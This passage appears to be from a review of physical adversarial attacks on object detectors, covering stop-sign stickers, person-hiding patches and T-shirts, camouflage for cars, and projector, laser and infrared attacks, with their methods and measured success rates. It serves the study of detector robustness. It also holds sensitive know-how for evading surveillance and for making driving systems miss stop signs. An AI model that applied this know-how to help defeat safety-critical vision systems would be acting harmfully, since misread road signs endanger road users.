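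The third sign's success depended heavily on its background. Against trees, the detector found the altered sign in a total of 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, the totals were 65 of 132 for the altered sign and 80 of 128 for the ordinary one. At close range against the sky, the detector found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames, slightly more often than the ordinary one. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that poor contrast with the trees might explain the missed detections, and Chen and colleagues objected that even a person would have had trouble seeing the sign.

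Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would. Even when added digitally, without printing, the smaller pattern hid distant signs only sometimes and failed on closer ones. They concluded that the need to predict a bounding box is a natural defence. Their printed sign had fooled a detector, but it looked strange and worked only in favourable conditions.

Lu and colleagues' experiments also suggest why the patterns had to be so coarse. When they shrank each picture to half its size and enlarged it again, the detector correctly detected all 10 signs that had been altered for a single picture. This barely helped against the patterns made for many views. They guessed that faint perturbations work by adding up many tiny numerical effects, as in the linear example, whereas coarse ones act as patterns that the network recognises.

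### A stop sign reported as a person

Chen and colleagues attacked the same type of detector in 2018 and left the white lettering on the sign untouched. People notice colour changes more readily on light surfaces, and the intact word kept the sign legible even when the changes to the red area were large. They designed one pattern to make Faster R-CNN label the sign as a person, one to make it label the sign as a sports ball, and one to produce any wrong label, each in a strong and a fainter version.

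They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A targeted attack counted as successful only if the target class had the highest score of anything detected. The strong patterns gave these results:

| Pattern | Target class reported | Stop sign missed or mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 93% |
| Sports ball | 40% | 93% |
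| Any wrong label | n/a | 73% |

All three failed at 60 degrees, an angle that Chen and colleagues had not simulated during optimisation. The fainter patterns did much worse. The detector labelled the person version as a person in only 13% of the photographs.

For the moving test, Chen and colleagues put a real stop sign beside each altered one in a parking lot. They drove towards each pair at 5 to 15 mph, starting about 200 feet (61 metres) away, and filmed with a phone on the windscreen. Over the three drives, the detector found the real sign in every frame but recognised an altered sign as a stop sign in 1 of 1,217.

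Because a real sign stood beside the altered one, distance, weather and background cannot explain why the detector missed only the altered sign. This makes the test much stronger evidence than the December experiment. The attack was less successful at producing a chosen label. Faster R-CNN labelled the person pattern as a person in 47% of frames and the ball pattern as a ball in 36%, and in nearly all the other frames it detected nothing there.

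These patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran their indoor photographs, 15 for each pattern, through seven other detectors and counted the photographs in which each one still found a stop sign. The pattern with no target had never been recognised as a stop sign in the parking lot, but six of the seven detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of it, and the seventh found one in 12. The person pattern fooled two of the seven in nearly every photograph but had little effect on most of the others.

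The signs were also conspicuous. The ball pattern looked like a ball painted in one corner, and Chen and colleagues expected people to notice that the signs were odd but still recognize them as stop signs. They conceded that a real car probably would not use an off-the-shelf detector trained to find sports balls.

### Posters and stickers

Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2 to YOLO v2 in the same year. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, which fits the October argument about position and context. They solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random during the optimisation. RP2's original size penalty also produced pixelated patterns that stopped working at a distance, so they replaced it with a total variation penalty, which favours smooth patterns.

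They made a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers for the top and bottom. Zhao and colleagues later estimated that the stickers covered 20% to 25% of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues filmed from 30 feet (9 metres) away until the sign left the picture, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test transfer. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign:

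| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

An attacker did not need to cover the whole sign to fool YOLO v2. The stickers failed mainly when part of the sign was out of frame, because a sticker might then be out of view too. Some of the poster's pattern was always visible.

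The figures for Faster R-CNN are harder to interpret. The version Eykholt and colleagues used reported an object only if its score reached 80%, so a sign with a score of 75% counted as hidden. Chen and colleagues had used a threshold of 30%. Eykholt and colleagues also did not report how often either detector missed an ordinary sign under the same conditions. Although the higher threshold made signs easier to hide, the stickers rarely fooled Faster R-CNN outdoors, so the results did not overturn the December finding that small patterns fail on that detector.

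The appearing attack was a preliminary test. Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of a patterned sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 reported nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The team spent less time on this attack and simulated fewer conditions, which may explain the wide range.

YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames in all four of Eykholt and colleagues' tests, so the majority vote across frames that Lu and colleagues had proposed would have missed it too. However, Eykholt and colleagues had not tested a moving vehicle or a complete driving system. They also found that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could erase the details the attack depended on, so that the detector could still recognise the sign from its shape, colour and lettering.

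### Longer distances and realistic backgrounds

Zhao and colleagues, who presented their work in November 2019, extended the distance to 25 metres and attacked both YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. Their experiments supported the October claim that context helps a detector. Outdoors, stickers hid a sign from YOLO v3 in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole, but in only 53% when it stood on one. Indoors, where stop signs are not normally found, the rates were 100% without a pole and 92.4% with one.

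Zhao and colleagues concluded that an attacker should optimise against backgrounds in which the object usually appears. They searched the web for pictures of stop signs and replaced each sign with the altered one at the same size and angle, estimating the angle from the ratio of the sign's width to its height. They also searched for pictures of roads and used a segmentation tool to find a suitable roadside spot for the altered sign. Using these backgrounds instead of random ones raised the average hiding rate from 31% to 53% on YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN, measured head-on from 5 to 25 metres.

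Attacking the network's intermediate layers produced a further gain on YOLO v3, from 53% to 60%. The method passed two versions of the same scene through the detector, one with an ordinary sign and one with an altered sign, and compared the features that the network extracted from each. The loss rewarded a large difference between these features, as well as low final scores. The attack was meant to disrupt the sign's features before later layers could combine them into a detection.

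Zhao and colleagues made the stickers cover 20% to 25% of the sign because the success rate in digital tests levelled off at about that size. They could shape the stickers like a butterfly, a company logo or letters to resemble graffiti or small advertisements. But stickers coloured red to blend in with the sign worked in only about 30% of outdoor frames.

Hiding worked better from far away and from the side. The success rate on YOLO v3 averaged 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It averaged 83% at 60 degrees and 60% head-on. Some of that advantage came from the detector itself, which missed the ordinary sign in 28% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 60 degrees, but in few or none in most other positions. Zhao and colleagues described their range of angles as a large improvement on ShapeShifter, whose limit they put at 15 degrees. But 15 degrees was the widest angle Chen and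 colleagues had tried at 15 to 20 feet, and at 5 feet their person pattern had worked at 45 degrees.

For the appearing attack, Zhao and colleagues used a poster 60 centimetres square with one pattern inside another. The whole poster looks small to the camera from far away, and its centre looks small from nearby. They could therefore aim both patterns at the part of YOLO v3 that finds small objects, which relies on fewer pixels and is easier to fool. On a cloudy day, YOLO v3 reported a false stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle tested. On a sunny day, reflections sharply reduced the success rate beyond 15 metres.

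Transfer depended strongly on the detector used to design the attack. Hiding stickers made for Faster R-CNN worked on four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those made for YOLO v3 mostly worked in fewer than 20%. The choice of detector cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also designed their patterns on Faster R-CNN and these transferred poorly. Zhao and colleagues' stickers may have transferred better because they were optimised over a wider range of backgrounds and views.

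On the road, Zhao and colleagues filmed from a car that started 25 metres from the sign and drove at 6 or 30 km/h. On a straight road at 30 km/h, the hiding attack worked in 72% of frames and the appearing attack in 76%. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 60% and 78%.

These averages do not show whether a car would have stopped, because the hiding attack weakened as the car got closer. Zhao and colleagues cited a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, so a car at that speed that first detects the sign from 10 metres away cannot stop in time. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so at 30 km/h it would be about 5 metres, plus the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. A car at that speed might miss the sign in most frames and still stop in time. Zhao and colleagues ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards, so no car acted on their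 output. Other researchers later tried such attacks on commercial cars.

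## Patches and clothing that hide people from detectors, 2018 to 2026

People are harder to hide from detectors than stop signs. Signs are flat, rigid and nearly identical, so an attacker can work out exactly where a pattern will sit. The body has no fixed spot for a pattern, and clothes fold as the wearer moves. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) point out in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that people differ in size, skin colour, pose and clothing, look different from behind, and appear in many kinds of places. As Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) note in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a printed shirt leaves the face, hands and legs in view, while a poster can cover a whole stop sign.

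### Patches away from the person

One way around these problems is to put the patch somewhere other than on the person. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) placed a small square in the top left corner of each image, labelled it as the only object in the picture, and adjusted its colours until the detector's output matched that label. On Faster R-CNN, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels labelled as a television cut mAP from 75.1% to about 1%. On YOLO, a larger patch with no chosen label cut mAP from 65.7% to zero according to the paper's summary, although the 20 class scores listed in the paper average 3.4%. Patches made on either detector worked almost as well on the other.

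Liu and colleagues called their patch, DPatch, practical for real-world attacks but tested it only on image files. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out that it could not be printed, because the optimiser did not keep pixel brightness within the valid range of 0 to 1 and a pixel could be brighter than white. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3, whose mAP on clean pictures was 40.9% at the confidence threshold they used. The original method lowered this to 4.9%, but a patch with colours kept within the limits lowered it only to 26.8%. The limits may not explain the whole difference, because Lee and Kolter also moved, rotated and resized the patch in the second test.

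Lee and Kolter suspected that the DPatch loss depended mostly on the one grid cell that contained the patch, so the detector could still detect the other objects with little effect on the loss. They instead optimised a patch to raise the detector's ordinary loss on the real objects, averaged over random patch positions, sizes and lighting. Restricted to valid colours, this patch cut mAP to 7.2%.

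Lee and Kolter then printed the patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam. YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects that the patch did not touch, including moving ones, though the paper gives no success rate. The patch had less effect on distant objects and had to be larger to hide them when it was at the side of the picture. It failed against the most confident detections. Even in the digital test, it had filled 4% to 8% of the picture, so on a street it would have to be large or close to the camera.

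### A board held in front of the body

Thys and colleagues put the patch on the person, printed on a piece of cardboard about 40 centimetres square. They minimised a loss with three parts:

L = α·L<sub>nps</sub> + β·L<sub>tv</sub> + L<sub>obj</sub>

L<sub>nps</sub> adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour, and is a simpler form of Sharif and colleagues' non-printability score. L<sub>tv</sub> is the total variation, and minimising it favours smooth patterns. L<sub>obj</sub> is the highest objectness score in the picture. Thys and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial.

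To compute the loss, they ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch onto the middle of each person it found. They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees and randomly changed its size, brightness and contrast. Because the detector supplied the bounding boxes, they needed no hand-labelled data. Attackers could therefore train on footage from the camera they want to evade.

Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the last term of the loss by measuring how many of the people YOLOv2 detected in clean images it still detected after a patch was added. Patches optimized to lower the score for the class "person" left 78% detected, only slightly better than random noise, which left 87%. Those that lowered the objectness score left 26%. Those that lowered the product of the two scores left 39%, and one of them resembled a teddy bear, another class that YOLOv2 detects. Thys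 and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors trained without that class.

These figures all come from image files. For the physical test, Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the board and judged that it worked "quite well", but did not count frames. The holder had to keep the board in the right position, and the patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### A shirt that folds

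Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern on a T-shirt and modelled how the cloth deforms. They used a thin-plate spline, a formula named after the way a thin metal sheet bends when pinned at several points. It gives the distance that each point of the flat print moves:

Δ(p) = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>φ + a<sub>2</sub>ψ + Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>·U(‖p<sub>i</sub> − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

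Here φ and ψ are the horizontal and vertical position of the point p, and the p<sub>i</sub> are control points whose movement is known. The computer applies the formula once for horizontal movement and once for vertical movement. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole print evenly. Each of the other terms adds a bend around one control point, with strength c<sub>i</sub>. If the middle of the hem rises by 10 pixels while its two ends stay in place, only the bending terms can reproduce the curve, because shifting, stretching and slanting keep straight lines straight.

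To get the control points, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it. Software located the corners of the squares, up to 128 in each frame, and matched them between frames. They then solved a set of linear equations to find the values of a and c that map each corner's position in one frame to its position in another. During the optimisation, EOT averaged over these warps as well as the usual changes in size, angle and light. They also fitted a formula to 960 printed samples to predict how each colour would look in print, and used this instead of a printability score.

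They filmed two or three people walking together, one of them in the adversarial shirt. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded:

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 cardboard patch | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| T-shirt pattern, no cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| T-shirt pattern with cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

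The cloth model made the attack much stronger, but the T-shirt patterns made with and without it both succeeded about a quarter less often when worn than in digital tests. Printing and the camera probably account for more of this loss than folds in the cloth do.

The detectors reported a person only if the score reached 0.7, a high threshold that made hiding easier. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the side. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not resolve the pattern. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 63% of frames when they ran in place but in only 32% when they sat, since sitting hid some of the print. Busy backgrounds made less difference.

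A shirt made to fool either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN rarely fooled the other, with success rates of 10% to 13% even in digital tests. Xu and colleagues therefore optimised one pattern against both detectors, giving more weight at each step to whichever one it was fooling less. In digital tests, this pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 53% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%.

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also modelled wrinkles, viewing angle and the body's curvature, reported higher success rates on YOLOv2, with a digital rate of 86.6% and physical rates of up to 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving. The 100% is a best case, so it does not mean that the printed clothes outperformed the digital version.

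### Printed clothing on many detectors

Wu and colleagues tested how well such patterns transfer between detectors. They trained patches on 10,000 photographs, using a loss that ignored any box whose score was already well below the threshold. When inserted into image files, a patch made for YOLOv2 cut that detector's average precision for people from 63.6% to 10.7%. It also cut the average precision of a version of Faster R-CNN, which was not used to train the patch, from 82.2% to 21.5%. However, a plain grey patch lowered the two figures to 48.0% and 50.0%, so covering part of the body accounts for about 30% of the drop for YOLOv2 and half of the drop for Faster R-CNN.

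When Wu and colleagues printed the YOLOv2 pattern on sweatshirts, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs and did not transfer well to other detectors. They counted a full success only if the detector drew no box on the person at all. Full successes account for only part of the drop in average precision, because the detector often drew several partial boxes on a wearer instead of one box around the whole person.

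Wu and colleagues used paper dolls to test why the patterns worked less well once printed. They printed photographs of people, laid printed patches on top and photographed the result. The dolls had no folds and little change of scene, yet the patches did only slightly better on them than on full-sized posters. They concluded that the camera caused most of the loss, through its processing, limited resolution and compression. A poster of the best pattern also performed poorly when held upside down, so the detector was not just reacting to bright colours or busy shapes.

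Wu and colleagues' results on cloth modelling contradicted those of Xu and colleagues. Adding thin-plate warps to the optimisation made the printed shirts less effective and also weakened the patch on posters and in image files. Wu and colleagues thought the warps had made the optimisation harder. The experiments also differed in ways that may matter. Xu and colleagues measured their warps on a real shirt and tested on video of people walking, while Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling and tested on still photographs. Neither result shows whether cloth modelling helps in general.

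### Patterns that look natural

All these patterns are garish, so a guard could notice a strange board or shirt without a detector. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a "trilemma" in which attacks usually trade effectiveness, stealth and robustness against one another.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, tried to make patches look like ordinary pictures. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling those it was trained on. The attack adjusts these numbers, rather than individual pixels, until the picture lowers the detector's scores, so every patch it tries is a picture the generator can draw. According to the paper's supplemental materials, they transferred the patches onto cotton T-shirts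 and filmed them with a webcam. People in several surveys found the patches more natural than earlier ones, and the paper describes their attack performance as "competitive".

Making a patch look natural can weaken it. The best pattern a generator can draw cannot beat the best of all possible patterns, though an optimiser may fail to find the latter. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several older attacks on eight detectors, using image files. The natural-looking patch was weaker than the 2019 cardboard patch on all eight, leaving mAP between 1 and 21 percentage points higher.

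In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) also thought that earlier methods rarely achieved both stealth and strength without much tuning. They replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Clothing may need less disguise than a road sign, since many people wear loud prints.

### A texture that works from every side

A more basic weakness of a chest patch is that the camera sees only a strip of it from the side and none of it from behind. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem. Covering a garment with copies of the patch is of limited help, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. In digital tests, the 2019 cardboard patch cut YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 35% when pasted whole. When Hu, Huang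 and colleagues tiled the patch and used a randomly cut piece of the tiling, average precision was 83%.

They therefore looked for a texture in which any piece would work. First they trained a network that turns a grid of random numbers into a pattern. Every layer applies the same operation at every position, so a larger grid gives a larger piece of cloth, and any piece cut from it is statistically like any other. They trained the network so that such pieces lowered the detector's scores. In the second stage, they fixed the network and searched for the best small block of numbers, treating its left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom, so that copies of the block laid side by side produce a repeating texture without seams. Random pieces lowered average precision to 47% after the first stage and 36% after the second, about as low as the whole cardboard patch did.

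A tailor made the printed polyester into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people wore them and turned slowly in a circle, 2 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors. Hu, Huang and colleagues averaged the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer over nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Detector | Average precision, digital | Wearer missed, adversarial T-shirt | Wearer missed, random colours |
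|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36% | 74% | 9% |
| YOLOv3 | 51% | 70% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42% | 93% | 0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 49% | 86% | 0% |

A strong attack lowers the first measure and raises the second, and one cannot be subtracted from the other. Still, the texture was not obviously weaker in print, perhaps because a shirt covers more of the body than a pasted patch and the camera was close. To get the YOLOv3 figure, Hu, Huang and colleagues halved the size of the video frames before testing, because the trained pattern mostly attacked the part of the detector that finds people who appear medium-sized in the frame.

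Wearers of the YOLOv2 shirt escaped detection almost every time when seen from the front or back, but less often from the side, where less of the cloth was in view. The shirt's success rate also fell with distance, from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres. A dress had a success rate of 89%, and a skirt 29%.

Whether the clothes fooled other detectors depended on which detector they were made for, as it had with Zhao and colleagues' stop-sign stickers. Shirts made for YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN, but shirts made for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv2 62% of the time and RetinaNet 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite in image files, where patches made for YOLO transferred well to Faster R-CNN but patches made for Faster R-CNN transferred less well to YOLO. This may be partly because a pasted patch covers the body, which makes a person harder for any detector to find, whereas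 a printed shirt covers only what a plain shirt would. Wu and colleagues' own YOLOv2 sweatshirts had also transferred poorly.

Hu, Huang and colleagues had avoided 3D models of clothing because software could not easily reproduce how cloth moves. AdvCaT, a 2023 method, used such models to design camouflage-like textures, combining EOT with thin-plate warps. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of adversarial clothes defeated several defences, including when people wore them. Defences that find and remove a patch may work poorly when the pattern covers a whole garment.

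### Pedestrian patches in 2026

Most of the rates above are for YOLOv2, from 2017, and Faster R-CNN, which is older. Yan and colleagues tested a new patch, TriPatch, on the more recent YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. They argue that earlier attacks targeted only one of a detector's outputs, so the rest of the detector could compensate. Two of the three main terms in their loss lower the scores of the "person" boxes and reduce the overlap between those boxes and the person's true position.

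The third term penalises overlap among the highest-scoring boxes. The detector's overlap filter always keeps the best box and removes others that overlap it, so spreading the boxes out should leave more of them in place, although Yan and colleagues write that the term helps the filter remove them. The term also shrinks when the boxes' scores fall, which may be why the attack was weaker without it. A fourth term keeps the patch smooth and its average brightness moderate, to help it work once printed.

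The table gives the mAP that remained in image files of pedestrians, where the detector's own output on clean pictures counts as 100%:

| Detector | Cardboard patch (2019) | Natural-looking patch (2021) | TriPatch (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.9% | 34.9% | 12.0% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4% | 19.8% | 6.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 16.2% | 25.5% | 7.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8% | 24.1% | 7.0% |
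| Faster R-CNN | 39.4% | 42.5% | 28.4% |

After YOLOv2, newer versions of YOLO were not consistently harder to fool. The 2019 method did about as well on YOLOv9 as on YOLOv3. TriPatch also transferred between detectors, keeping mAP below 45% whichever detector was used to make the patch and whichever was attacked. The comparison did not include a plain patch, though, and Wu and colleagues' grey patch showed how much a detector's performance can fall just because something covers the body. The results also provide little evidence about detectors released since YOLOv9 came out in 2024.

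In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles, and found that the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead. They call 1.5 metres, the greatest distance they tested, far range for surveillance, but Xu and colleagues tested at several times that distance in 2019. The 2022 clothing lost two-thirds of its effect by 7 metres.

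## Painted vehicles, projected light and infrared, 2019 to 2026

A patch on one car door is out of view from the other side, just as a patch worn by a person can go out of view when they turn around. Paint or vinyl film can cover the whole car body and, unlike cloth, doesn't fold. The attacker still has to know how every spot of paint will look from every direction, so researchers design the pattern on a 3D model of the car. Other attackers shine light on the object or alter the camera instead of changing the paint.

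### How a gradient reaches the paint

The attack starts with a 3D model of the car covered in a random texture, the flat image that holds its paint. A rendering program, or renderer, draws the car from a chosen viewpoint and in chosen light, and the detector scores the picture. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, used this loss, which the attack minimises:

L = E<sub>t∼T</sub>[−log(1 − max C(x<sub>t</sub>))]

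t is one combination of viewpoint and lighting, x<sub>t</sub> is the image rendered under those conditions, and max C is the highest score for the car in any box. The loss is 2.3 when the top score is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.1. As in EOT, E is the average over all the conditions in T.

The computer then works backwards. The detector's gradient gives the effect of each pixel in the picture on the loss. The renderer's gradient gives the contribution of each point of paint to that pixel. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the pixels gives the effect of the paint on the loss:

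∂L/∂η<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂L/∂x<sub>i</sub>)·(∂x<sub>i</sub>/∂η<sub>k</sub>)

where η<sub>k</sub> is point k of the texture and x<sub>i</sub> is pixel i of the picture. Suppose that a point of paint contributes 60% of one pixel's brightness and 20% of another's. Brightening the first pixel by one unit would lower the loss by 0.5, and brightening the second would raise it by 0.3. Brightening the paint by one unit then changes the loss by 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.24, so the computer makes that point slightly brighter. It does the same for every other point, averages over a batch of viewpoints and draws the car again in its new paint.

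In 2017, Athalye and colleagues passed a gradient through a renderer for their 3D-printed turtle. A car in a street is harder to render realistically because its windscreen is transparent, its paint reflects light and it casts a shadow on the road. Game engines such as Unreal Engine render these effects well, but they don't provide a gradient.

### From simulated cars to model cars

*CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2019) worked around the missing gradient by training a second network, a clone, to imitate the simulator and the detector together, then using the clone to search for a pattern. Suryanto and colleagues argue that such black-box methods are bound to be weaker than methods that use the real gradient.

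The next two methods used neural renderers, which do supply a gradient. *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS; Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tried to draw the model's attention away from the car while keeping the pattern inconspicuous to people. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) painted the car's entire exterior, whereas DAS painted only part of it. But these renderers drew the car separately from the street, and it was then pasted on top. In the DAS pictures, the windscreen was opaque and the car cast no shadow.

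For DTA, Suryanto and colleagues trained a network to imitate the game engine. They used CARLA, a driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, to render cars in plain colours at dozens of places, from 5 metres away and at 45-degree intervals around the car. The network received a picture of a car in one colour and learned to predict how it would look in another, in the same place and light. The first picture already contained the shadows and reflections, so the network only had to carry them over to the new paint.

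During the attack, the network repaints the car with the current pattern, the computer puts the car back into its scene, and the gradient passes from the detector back through the network to the pattern. Suryanto and colleagues optimised a small tile that repeats over the whole car. The repeated tile is easier to apply to a real vehicle than a single large picture, and it looks more consistent from different angles.

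Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *ACTIVE* that their DTA pattern from a year earlier looked like a bright mosaic and was misplaced on curved surfaces, because the method projected it onto the car as if the bodywork were flat. *ACTIVE* instead projects the tile from three directions and chooses between them according to which way each part of the surface faces. This needs no map of a particular car's panels, so the team could optimise one pattern on five cars at once and test it on five others.

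Suryanto and colleagues also changed the loss, because lowering only the score for "car" may lead the detector to report the vehicle as a truck instead of missing it. The ACTIVE loss takes every box whose IoU with the vehicle exceeds 0.5, multiplies its objectness score by its score for each class, and lowers the highest product, whatever the class. To make the pattern less conspicuous, they adapted the non-printability score by replacing the printer's colours with the most common colours in the background.

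Suryanto and colleagues report that ACTIVE beat the earlier camouflages on 15 models, including YOLOv7. They also rebuilt the FCA pattern in Unreal Engine, where the detector found the car normally, although the FCA pictures had shown it escaping detection. This is good evidence that a pattern's effectiveness can depend on the renderer used to make it, but weaker evidence for ranking the methods, because they had trained their own renderer on pictures from the engine they used for the comparison.

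None of the five teams painted a full-size car. Zhang and colleagues tested CAMOU only in simulation, and the other four used toy or scale models for their physical tests, including a scaled-down Tesla Model 3 for DTA. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes another camouflage, CAC, whose developers 3D-printed a complete model vehicle and reported success from all sides. Tests on a model car can show that a pattern survives printing and works from many angles, but not how a full-size panel reflects the sun or what a camera records from 50 metres away. Even on die-cast vehicles, Shrestha and colleagues' printed roof decals never worked.

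### The wrapped Toyota Yaris

In August 2026, security specialist Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of Swearingen's patterns and drove it past a real Flock number-plate camera. Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026) reported Swearingen's claim that the car had become hard for surveillance algorithms to classify. "We proved it was effective," he said in an interview that TechSpot quotes.

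Swearingen says his patterns, which he sells on clothing under the name noRecognition, have defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. A model generates a pattern, tests it against the detection software and adjusts it if the software still finds the object. Fast Company Middle East reports 31.7 million tests, all digital. Swearingen has kept his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't prepare for them. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, his material includes little technical explanation.

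Donut Media's video of the tests, which Carscoops (2026) described in September, supports a much narrower claim. The camera classified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence, and Swearingen said that it saves a picture only above 75%. The camera still detected the car with its body wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. Carscoops mentions no run with a plain wrap over the body and windows, so covering the windows may have mattered more than the pattern.

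Donut Media helped wrap the car, so its test was not independent. No independent test appears to have been published by early October 2026. One may be hard to arrange, since IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, says Flock has repeatedly blocked it from buying the company's products.

### Light on the object

An attacker who uses a lamp instead of paint can switch it off once the target has passed. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) used a projector to shine a pattern onto a stop sign. *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) used a coloured beam, and *Shadows Can Be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used an object that blocks light to cast a shadow. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, presented in February 2026) used infrared light, which people can't see. Earlier, *Adversarial camera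 stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) used dots stuck on the lens to change the light entering the camera.

| Carrier | What the sensor records | Limits set by ambient light | Can the attacker switch it off? | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector | The sign's colours plus the projected ones | Fails in bright light | Yes | Up to 99% in dim settings |
| Laser beam | A coloured streak across the picture | Washed out by bright light | Yes | 100% indoors, 77% outdoors |
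| Shadow | A darker shape on the sign | Needs a strong, directional light | Yes, by removing the object that casts it | 98% and 90% on two sets of image files; over 95% of the time with a moving camera |
| Infrared lamp | A reddish tint with gaps in it | Physical tests reached 1,100 lux | Yes | 80% to 100% outdoors with a still camera |
| Lens sticker | Faint blurred dots in every picture | Method assumes sufficient light | No | Chosen label about half the time |

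These rates cannot be used to rank the attacks because the tests differed. Most used classifiers given a cropped sign or a single object, which are easier to fool than detectors. Some attackers also sought a particular wrong label, while others accepted any wrong label.

Projection attacks work less well in bright ambient light because a projector can only add to the light already there. Suppose a projector adds 200 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) to a sign. At dusk, with 120 lux already on the sign, it more than doubles the light. In daylight of 10,000 lux, it adds only 2%, and the pattern almost disappears. Shadow attacks need bright ambient light because they work by blocking it.

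How a projected colour looks also depends on the sign's own colour. A red surface reflects little blue light, for example, so the attacker has to predict how each colour will look on each part of the sign. SLAP needs a separate projection model for each type of sign. Zimmer and colleagues also object that projectors are bulky and that the light on the sign is conspicuous.

An attacker using a laser can adjust little more than the beam's colour, width, strength and position, while a printed patch has thousands of separate colours to adjust. *Embodied Laser Attack* (2023) argues that having so few settings makes EOT less effective for lasers, because there may be no single setting that works from many viewpoints. Its method instead adjusts the beam as the scene changes. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, note that constant adjustment made earlier laser attacks on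 vehicle cameras difficult to use in real time.

### Infrared light through a printed film

Many camera sensors detect near-infrared light, which people can't see. A filter in front of the sensor can block this light, but according to Zimmer and colleagues, carmakers often leave it out because it adds cost and impairs night vision and lane-marking detection. The researchers' attack assumes a camera without this filter.

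One attack on signs uses an infrared lamp behind a transparent film printed with black squares. The squares block the infrared, so the parts of the sign they shade keep their ordinary colours while the rest takes on a tint. The equipment costs less than $50, and each film costs about $0.10. Earlier infrared lasers cost thousands of dollars and could not reliably produce a chosen label.

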